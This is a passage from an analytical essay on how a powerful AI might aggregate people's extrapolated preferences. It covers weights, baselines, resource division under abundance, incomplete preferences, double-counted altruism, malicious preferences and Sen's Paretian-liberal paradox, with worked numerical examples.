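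A baseline can narrow the choice of weights without comparing people's utilities, because each person's result is compared only with what that person would have had otherwise. In the quarter disc, a baseline of (0.3, 0.3) excludes both ends of the arc, so Ada's utility must lie between 0.3 and about 0.95, and neither neighbour's weight can be more than about 3.2 times the other's. A baseline also has a practical purpose, because people who expect the AI to make them worse off may try to stop the project.

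One reply was that some people could end up worse off as long as nobody could predict who they would be. But people could study the AI's design, learn that they would lose, and oppose it.

The strongest objection is that a baseline can protect injustice. If a slaveholder gets much of their utility from keeping a slave, a baseline of present circumstances would forbid freeing the slave, because the slaveholder would be worse off than now. A baseline that gives everyone an equal chance of becoming dictator avoids favouring present circumstances, but Arbital warns that it gives dangerous bargaining power to people who would use a dictatorship to harm others. Choosing a baseline is therefore also a moral decision, and it can matter as much as choosing weights.

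### Dividing one resource

How much the weights matter depends on how quickly people's utility levels off as they get more resources. Suppose the AI divides a fixed amount of energy among several people. Person $i$ gets a share $x_i$, the shares sum to 1, and nobody cares about anyone else's share.

If each person's utility is the logarithm of their share, the AI maximises

$$\sum_i w_i \ln x_i.$$

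At the maximum, $w_i/x_i$ is the same for everyone, as in the example of the market's weights. So if the weights sum to 1, each person's share equals their weight.

If each person's utility equals their share, the person with the largest weight gets everything, even if someone else's weight is only slightly smaller.

Now suppose that each person's utility rises in proportion to their share until they have 1% of the energy, and then stops rising. Fifty people can all reach their maximum utility with half the energy, so the Pareto frontier is a single utility vector. Maximizing the weighted sum gives that vector for any positive weights.

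| Utility | Fifty people with equal weights | One person has 51% of the weight and 49 others have 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the share | 2% each | 51% for that person, 1% for each of the others |
| Equal to the share | All divisions tie | Everything for that person |
| Levels off at 1% | At least 1% each | At least 1% each |

Leaving the weights open is therefore disastrous in the middle row. It is harmless in the bottom row, but only if there is enough for everyone. If 200 people each wanted 1%, the hundred with the largest weights would get what they want and the rest would get nothing.

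### Does abundance make the weights unimportant?

Drexler (2024) argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that AI could expand resources so much that people would have little reason to fight over their shares. He considers two actors with logarithmic utility. If total resources grow by half, each has a strong incentive to take 90% instead of 50%. If total resources grow a thousandfold, half is already such a large gain that taking more seems much less important.

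However, with logarithmic utility, going from 50% to 90% adds ln 1.8, or about 0.59, whatever the total. Drexler argues in a note on this problem that fixed utility functions describe people poorly over such large ranges of wealth, since most people would be far more motivated to double their present wealth than to double a life-changing windfall.

His argument also works with fixed utility functions if trying to take more is risky. Suppose each actor has half of today's resources, and an actor who tries to take 90% and fails keeps only what it has now. The table gives the risk of failure below which trying has a higher expected utility than accepting half of the larger total.

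| Utility | Resources grow by half | Resources grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to resources | 71% | 44% |
| Logarithmic | 59% | 8% |
| Proportional, but levels off at ten times present holdings | 71% | 0% |

Abundance therefore makes peaceful sharing much more attractive to actors whose utility levels off, but has far less effect on actors who always want more. Drexler adds that a conflict could destroy far more than the prize, which would make sharing more attractive still. He acknowledges that some people value power over others, and that growth doesn't solve this problem.

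Even if everyone cooperates, the result may be very unequal. Drexler calls an outcome Paretotopian if almost everyone is better off than now and almost nobody is worse off. If resources grow a thousandfold, Ben could get 0.1% of the total and still have twice as much as today, while Ada has the other 99.9%. The more resources grow, the less a baseline of present circumstances protects anyone's share. Drexler expects people to support outcomes that they consider reasonably fair, but this is a prediction about politics, and his definition doesn't require fairness.

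MacAskill and Moorhouse examine a similar hope for groups with different moral views. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of society, while a small group wants to maximize total well-being in the universe. If the majority got the Milky Way and the minority got all the other reachable galaxies, both would get nearly everything they want. Some views can also be satisfied with the same resources. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create a society of very blissful and very wise beings.

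We can reproduce the galaxy example by giving one of the fifty people a utility equal to their share of the energy, while the other 49 still need only 1% each. If that person's weight is at most a hundred times anyone else's, they get 51% and everyone else is satisfied. But if two of the fifty have a utility equal to their share, the other 48 get what they need, and the remaining 52% all goes to whichever of the two has the larger weight.

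This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse are less optimistic about views on which value keeps rising in proportion to resources. If two such views differ on the best use of a galaxy, a compromise may be little better by either view than dividing the galaxies between them. The post *Stratified Utopia* describes a similar division, with nearby resources for ordinary values and distant ones for more exotic values. A commenter objected that holders of many competing views would still want the distant resources.

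Abundance could even make such conflicts more common. Once extra wealth adds little to some of their goals, people spend it on the goals it still advances. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that these may be selfish, such as collecting galaxies or having thousands of blissful copies of oneself. They estimate that billionaires' philanthropy is only about 6% of the income their wealth could produce. This is weak evidence about a far richer future, but it gives no reason to think that great wealth makes people generous.

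The timing of an agreement also matters. People who bargain now may settle for goods they lack but would soon have enough of. If they wait until they are very rich, only the wishes that can never be fully satisfied will remain. The result depends too on who has power and, as with Shapley's weights, on what happens if negotiations fail.

### Goals that don't rank every option

The Pareto-style target assumes that everyone's extrapolated goals can be written as utilities. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt this even for a single person. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option, yet not be indifferent between them. If they were indifferent, a small extra payment for moving would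 make them prefer to move, but they may still have no preference. A utility function can't represent this, because it always gives one option a higher number or both the same number.

Gaps like this can make efficiency almost useless as a guide. Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, studies people whose choices depend on circumstances such as what they already own or when they choose. Economists often say that such a person prefers one option to another only if they would not choose the other way in any of these circumstances. Mandler shows that the set of Pareto optima can then have as many dimensions as the set of all allocations, and that in some cases every allocation is efficient.

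Suppose Ada and Ben have divided ten apples and ten pears between them. If Ada always values a pear at 1.5 apples and Ben always values one at 0.7, any division where Ada has some apples and Ben has some pears is inefficient, because both would gain by swapping an apple for a pear. But suppose Ada's value for a pear varies with her mood from 0.9 to 2.1 apples, and Ben's varies from 0.5 to 1.1. Ada then needs at least 1.11 pears for each apple she gives up to be sure of gaining, while Ben can give at most 0.91 to be sure of the same. Swaps in the other direction fail too, so every division is efficient.

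Mandler's solution is to compare people separately for each group of goods. Suppose each neighbour's satisfaction from each fruit rises with the square root of the number they have, but neither neighbour has a settled view of how apples compare with pears. A planner who counts their satisfaction from each fruit equally would give each of them five apples and five pears. The planner has to compare Ada with Ben, but doesn't have to decide for either of them how much a pear is worth. Mandler proves that this method selects a single allocation if satisfaction from each group of goods depends only on the goods in that group and each further unit adds less than the last. The allocation is efficient by people's own preferences if those preferences have large enough gaps, but otherwise it may not be.

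When goals are incomplete, the choice of outcome therefore depends mostly on comparisons between people and little on efficiency. This is a difficulty for a Pareto-style target, which is meant to make progress without such comparisons.

A commenter on Mennen's post expected extrapolation to make people's preferences rational before the AI combined them. But whoever designs the extrapolation then decides how to fill the gaps in those preferences. If a pear's value is set at 1.5 apples for Ada and 0.7 for Ben, most divisions of the fruit become inefficient, but if it is set at one apple for both, and each cares only about how many pieces of fruit they get, every division stays efficient. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt there is one correct procedure, since people can disagree about how to resolve inconsistencies and how far reflection may take them from their present views.

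Extrapolation also assumes that there is a settled result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's goals can change in ways that aren't corrections, for example when someone takes up a new way of life. Instead of one AI that serves humanity's combined preferences, they propose many AI systems, each following standards for its role that the people concerned agree on. A good assistant would explain the options to someone facing a hard choice, without pretending to know which is best. This respects the gaps in people's goals, but an AI that allocates a shared resource has to act even when the people concerned can't rank the results.

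### Whose goals count

Coherent extrapolated volition includes all living humans. Arbital defends this choice as one people could agree on before anyone knows the results. If Alice wants the AI to follow only her own extrapolated goals, she has little to offer Carol and Dennis, who would rather be included themselves. This argument is fairly persuasive for people whose support the project needs, but weaker for those who can't give or withhold support, such as infants, future generations and animals.

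MacAskill and Moorhouse write that people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and that chickens can't protest as mistreated groups of people have. Arbital suggests that animals don't need to be counted directly, because a minority of humans who strongly oppose cruelty should be able to prevent it when hardly anyone gains much from it. But this approach protects animals only to the extent that humans would care about them after reflection.

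Including animals in a Pareto-style target wouldn't protect them either. Suppose factory farms give humans a utility of 10 and chickens 0, while free-range farms give humans 9 and chickens 6. If we count only humans, factory farming is the only efficient plan. Counting chickens too makes free-range farming efficient, but factory farming remains efficient because switching away from it would make humans worse off.

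The same holds in general. If an outcome is efficient for one group and no other outcome gives the group the same utilities, it stays efficient when we count more beings, because every alternative makes someone in the original group worse off. Counting more beings therefore tends to make the target less demanding. A weighted sum rules out factory farming here only if chickens have more than a sixth of the humans' weight.

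The number of people can also depend on what people do. Mennen's argument assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences, because otherwise people could gain influence by creating others who share their goals, or by changing or removing those who don't. If Ada made a thousand copies of herself, each with the same weight as Ben and a utility equal to the logarithm of its share, she and her copies would get 99.9% of the energy. Counting only people alive when the AI starts work prevents this, but later generations would then matter only as much as those people care about them.

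## Preferences about other people's lives

When the AI divided a fixed amount of energy, we assumed that nobody cared about anyone else's share. But parents want their children to do well, and some people want others to suffer. Before adding up utilities, we have to decide whether each person's utility should cover only their own welfare or everything they prefer.

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi defends a principle he calls preference autonomy, which says that only a person's own wants can ultimately determine what is good for that person. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), he adds that happiness is a poor substitute for preferences, because people want real success and real love, not a convincing illusion of them. And parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children's happiness, not the pleasure of having helped.

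### Counting a child three times

Altruism of this kind causes a problem for the sum. Hänni's *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* separates a person's own welfare $x_i$ from the utility $u_i$ that the person tries to maximise:

$$u_i = \sum_j c_{ij} x_j.$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is how much person $i$ cares about person $j$, and everyone cares about themselves with a strength of 1.

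Suppose two parents are thinking of splitting the cost of an expensive toy for their child. The child would gain 10 units of welfare and each parent would lose 9. Each parent cares about the child as much as about themselves but doesn't care about the other parent, and the child is selfish.

| Effect of buying the toy | First parent | Second parent | Child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On personal welfare | –9 | –9 | 10 | –8 |
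| On utility, including care for others | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

All three want the toy, so buying it is a Pareto improvement by their preferences, but it lowers their total welfare by 8. The sum of their utilities still rises because the child's gain counts in all three utilities, while each parent's loss counts only in that parent's own.

If person $i$'s utility has weight $w_i$, person $j$'s welfare has a total weight of $\sum_i w_i c_{ij}$. With equal weights on the three utilities, the child's welfare has a weight of 3 and each parent's has a weight of 1. To make everyone's welfare count equally, we would have to give the child's utility a weight of –1. So no nonnegative weights on these utilities produce an unweighted sum of welfare.

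The parents make this mistake, if it is one, because each ignores what the other loses. If they cared about each other more than a ninth as much as about themselves, both would refuse to buy the toy. Hänni's primer lists several conditions under which a Pareto improvement, judged by people's preferences, can't lower total welfare. One is that at least one person affected is a perfect altruist, whose utility is everyone's total welfare. Another is that only one person loses welfare, provided nobody cares more about someone else than about themselves. If total welfare fell, that person's utility would fall at least as much, so they would object.

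Harsanyi's theory doesn't avoid the triple counting, because the utilities it adds up come from personal preferences, which favour one's family and friends. Harsanyi distinguishes these from moral preferences, which give everyone's interests the same weight.

Multiple counting is also unfair to people with few friends. Suppose two sick children need the only dose of a medicine. One has ten relatives who each care about her as much as about themselves, and the other is an orphan whom nobody cares about. The first child's welfare counts eleven times and the orphan's once, so the sum of preferences favours the first child even if the orphan would benefit ten times as much. This seems to me a good reason to leave concern for others out of the sum, even when it is kind. Leaving a preference out doesn't forbid people to act on it, so the parents can still buy the toy with their own money.

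But leaving out concern for others has a drawback too, because some policies are Pareto improvements only if that concern is counted. In another of Hänni's examples, a country has ten million rich people, and ten million poor people live outside it. Each rich person is 100 times as wealthy as each poor person, and everyone's welfare is the logarithm of their wealth. If a rich person gives $100 to a poor one, the recipient gains about 100 times as much welfare as the donor loses. Someone who cares about each stranger a thousandth as much as about themselves would not make this donation, since they would value the recipient's gain at only a tenth of their own loss. But the same person would strongly support a law that makes every rich person give $100, because it helps ten million people while still taking only $100 from them. If all the rich feel this way, the law is a Pareto improvement by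 everyone's preferences, though not by their personal welfare. The law also increases the equal-weight sum of welfare, even without counting anyone's generosity.

It is also hard to say what counts as part of a person's own welfare. If a mother never learns that her child is dying abroad, she may feel no worse, but many people would say her life has gone worse. Counting only her feelings ignores Harsanyi's point about illusions, but if we count her wish for the child to live, we count the child's life more than once.

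### Wanting someone to suffer

Hostile preferences are harder to deal with. Suppose Bob believes that Alice is a heretic and that a powerful AI would have a duty to punish her. He would rather have no AI than one that improves her life and leaves her free.

| Option | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Total with one Bob | Total with five Bobs | Total with eleven Bobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (the baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
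| The AI leaves Alice free | 1 | –1 | 0 | –4 | –10 |
| The AI punishes Alice | –10 | 1 | –9 | –5 | 1 |

Any move between two of these options makes either Alice or Bob worse off, so all three are Pareto efficient, and the Pareto criterion gives no reason to spare Alice.

The weighted sum does rank the options, but its ranking depends on how many people share Bob's view. If everyone has the same weight, eleven people like Bob are enough for punishment to win, even though Alice loses ten times as much as any of them gains. With two to nine such people, the best option is to have no AI, so Alice isn't punished but still loses the benefit it could have given her. If a crueller punishment made Alice lose 10,000 units, 10,001 people like Bob would be enough to outweigh her loss.

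Voting doesn't protect her either, as Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. If 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly enjoy seeing the AI hurt the other 49%, the AI will hurt them under any voting rule that always picks the option that beats every other in a majority vote.

Some ways of setting the weights, such as the variance rule, could give one person control. Suppose there are a million equally likely options, and one person gives a utility of 1 to a single option and 0 to all the others. The standard deviation is about 0.001, so dividing by it puts the favourite about 1,000 above every other option. For someone who gives 1 to half the options and 0 to the rest, the rescaled difference is only 2. The first person can therefore outvote almost 500 people of the second kind. This influence grows with the square root of the number of options,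 and about $3 \times 10^{20}$ options would be enough to outvote eight billion people. Cederborg thinks an AI would face that many, because it could build so many slightly different successors. The result depends on treating each successor as a separate and equally likely option, an assumption one can reject. But it shows that a rule meant to give everyone an equal say can give far more influence to someone who cares about only one option.

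Negotiation can also reward cruelty, because people will accept worse agreements from those who want to hurt them more. Cederborg examines a version of coherent extrapolated volition in which delegates for all people bargain, and a randomly chosen delegate decides if they fail to agree. With only Alice and Bob, failure means an even chance of freedom or punishment for Alice, which has an expected utility of –4.5 for her and 0 for Bob. Bob therefore won't agree to leave her free, which is worth –1 to him. If he wanted a punishment that harmed Alice by 100 units instead of 10, failure would be worth –49.5 to her, and she would accept the certainty of the milder punishment to avoid that risk.

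### When every change harms someone

Permitting only Pareto improvements on the baseline would protect Alice from punishment, but it would also rule out leaving her free, because Bob prefers having no AI to that outcome. A lottery between freedom and punishment doesn't help, because Alice would accept it only if the chance of freedom were at least 10/11, and Bob only if it were at most 1/2.

Cederborg argues that this would happen with any large population. Whatever a powerful AI does, even if it does nothing, someone will consider the result worse than the baseline. An AI that may only make Pareto improvements then has no permitted actions. This takes only one person who insists on something and one who refuses it. If one person in a hundred million thought like Bob, there would still be about 80 such people among eight billion.

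This argument is strongest when it involves people whom nothing could compensate. If the AI could also improve Bob's own life by 2 units, leaving Alice free would give each of them a utility of 1, and both would prefer that to the baseline. Bob would still block this if his objection outweighed anything the AI could offer him, even if the objection weren't infinitely strong. Some people certainly have hostile preferences. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic experiments, such as "money burning" games, that illustrate people's willingness to make others worse off at a cost to themselves. But someone who pays a limited price to hurt a stranger might also accept a payment not to. Cederborg's claim that, among billions of people, no action would be acceptable to everyone is therefore plausible but unproven.

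Even if the claim is true, a Pareto optimum can still exist. If the baseline is feasible and no feasible option is a Pareto improvement on it, then the baseline is a Pareto optimum by definition. If a world without the AI is no longer possible, the AI can still leave Alice free or punish her, and both options are efficient. More generally, a closed and bounded feasible set always contains a Pareto optimum, however much people hate one another.

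Conflict thus leaves fewer Pareto improvements but tends to make more outcomes efficient. Cederborg's argument is a serious problem for an AI that must not make anyone worse off than a baseline, because that rule gives every fanatic a veto. An AI that only has to reach the Pareto frontier can always find a permitted outcome, but the permitted outcomes include punishing Alice.

### Would better-informed people still be cruel?

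One reply is that extrapolation would remove wishes like Bob's. Harsanyi already distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, from the true preferences the person would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a calm state of mind. If Bob hates Alice because of a false rumour, or is acting in a rage he would later regret, his true preferences don't include her punishment.

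But some people's cruelty may not depend on any mistake. Bob may know everything about Alice and still think heretics deserve to suffer. Harsanyi accepted that hostile preferences could be true preferences in his sense.

The effect of a few people staying hostile depends on the alignment target. If 200 people want Alice punished and reflection changes the minds of 90% of them, the remaining 20 still outweigh her in an equal-weight sum. If it changes the minds of 95%, ten remain, and punishing her only ties with the baseline. If only Pareto improvements are allowed, one hostile person who can't be compensated is enough to block her freedom.

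The designers could choose a method of extrapolation that is sure to make everyone kind. This would protect Alice, but it would replace what Bob would want after reflection with what the designers think he should want. They could remove any other value they disliked in the same way.

### Leaving malice out of the sum

Harsanyi preferred to exclude hostile preferences openly. He thought social utility should ignore sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when these are true preferences. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another. Bob would remain a member of the moral community, but his hostile preferences wouldn't count. Harsanyi noted that another utilitarian, J. J. C. Smart, disagreed.

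If Bob cares about the three options only out of hostility, his utility is then 0 in each. Leaving Alice free becomes a Pareto improvement over both alternatives, and the number of people who share his wish no longer matters.

Excluding malicious preferences is the most direct solution, but it means overruling people even when they all agree. Suppose Ada and Ben hate each other, so that each one's utility is their own welfare minus twice the other's. If both lose 1 unit of welfare, each one's utility rises by 1 (–1 + 2), so both prefer this even though it leaves both worse off. A planner who excludes malice will refuse, which violates the Pareto condition for Ada and Ben's actual preferences. I think the planner is right, but Harsanyi's theorem then applies only to preferences from which someone has already removed the malice.

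Deciding which preferences to exclude is harder. A victim may want an attacker imprisoned out of revenge, for justice or to protect others. Someone who wants the rich to have less may be envious or may care about equality. In a note, Harsanyi mentioned the philosopher Leonard Nelson's distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, and regretted that Nelson gave no clear criterion. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory would be a major advance, but left the problem for another occasion.

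People's rankings alone can't provide the criterion. An essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) shows this with the biblical judgment of Solomon, in which two women claim the same child and the king proposes to cut it in half. The real mother would rather give the child up than see it die, while the other woman would rather see it die than let the mother have it.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
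|---|---|---|---|
| Real mother | She gets the child | The other woman gets the child | The child dies |
| Other woman | She gets the child | The child dies | The real mother gets the child |

The essay then applies the same pattern to a dispute over a nature reserve. A nature lover would most like to leave the reserve alone, then to build a swimming pool, then a tennis court. A sports enthusiast most wants the pool, then the tennis court, then an untouched reserve. The two pairs of rankings have the same form, but only the second woman's preferences are horrifying. We can tell the cases apart only by knowing what the options are and what the preferences reveal about the people who hold them.

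Cederborg argues that each individual needs meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. Alice could then reject Bob's wish that she suffer and keep her mother's wish that she do well. This avoids the need for a general theory of malice, but it requires a way to decide which preferences are about Alice. Bob could describe his preference as a wish to live under an ethical AI, without mentioning her. And if Alice were dangerous, she might reject other people's wish that the AI stop her.

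### Rights outside the sum

We could also leave everyone's preferences as they are and limit what the AI may do to satisfy them. If Alice has a right not to be punished for her beliefs, the AI maximises the sum only over the options that respect that right. In the example, this rules out punishment however many people want it. But with two or more people like Bob, the total is still higher with no AI than with Alice left free. So Alice would need further rights to guarantee her any benefit from the AI.

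Harsanyi preferred to derive rights from utility. He thought we should choose the general rules that would produce the most utility if everyone knew and followed them. Stable rights do well by this test, because people can plan around them and have better reasons to cooperate. But if enough people want heretics punished, the best rules might permit it, so Alice's right still depends on excluding malicious preferences first.

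Placing rights outside the sum makes them more secure, but it can conflict with efficiency. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved this using a very weak requirement of liberty, that at least two people each have the final say over one private choice. No rule can guarantee even this much, always follow unanimous preferences and still give an answer for every possible combination of preferences.

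His example involves two people whom economists call Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd be corrupted by it. Lewd would enjoy the book, but would enjoy making Prude read it even more. We can represent these rankings with utilities:

| Who reads the book | Prude's utility | Lewd's utility | Total, equal weights |
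|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Prude | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Lewd | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, Prude should decide, and he prefers that nobody read it. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide, and he chooses to read it. But both would rather Prude read it than Lewd. The ranking is therefore circular, because nobody reading it beats Prude reading it, which beats Lewd reading it, which beats nobody reading it.

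If each of them chooses their own reading, Lewd reads the book. This is the only inefficient outcome of the three, so no sum of these utilities with positive weights can select it. With equal weights, the AI would make Prude read a book he doesn't want to read.

Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham replied that liberalism protects a choice only when it doesn't affect anyone else's welfare. Sen (1971), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, called this version of liberalism an "empty box", because it would protect people only when nobody objects to what they do. His answer is convincing, because on Hillinger and Lapham's view Bob's objection would be enough to remove any presumption in favour of Alice's freedom.

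Prude and Lewd could avoid the inefficiency with a contract in which Prude agrees to read the book and Lewd agrees not to. Each would give up a right voluntarily. But someone would have to check that Prude reads the book, and enforcing this could be more intrusive than letting them make their own choices. Alice has even less to gain from a contract, since Bob objects to her going unpunished.

Another way to avoid the conflict is to assume that people don't have preferences about one another's private choices. This works in practice if the assumption is true, but it makes liberty depend on everyone else's good will. List's *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that this solution isn't easily available to people with a republican view of freedom, on which being free means that others lack the power to interfere at will. On that view, the fact that nobody currently wants to punish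 Alice isn't enough to make her free. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has since shown that rights can also conflict with the Pareto principle when people describe and understand the same events differently.

If we count only what each man wants for himself, Lewd gains 1 from reading the book, Prude loses 1 if he has to read it, and neither cares what the other does. Lewd reading the book is then the only efficient outcome, and it respects both men's rights. So whether respecting their rights is inefficient here depends on which preferences we count. But it isn't always this clear which preferences to leave out. INET asks whether the owner of a painting has the right to destroy it, and whether it matters that the painting is a masterpiece. If art lovers' distress counts against the owner, we need a reason why Prude's distress doesn't count against Lewd.
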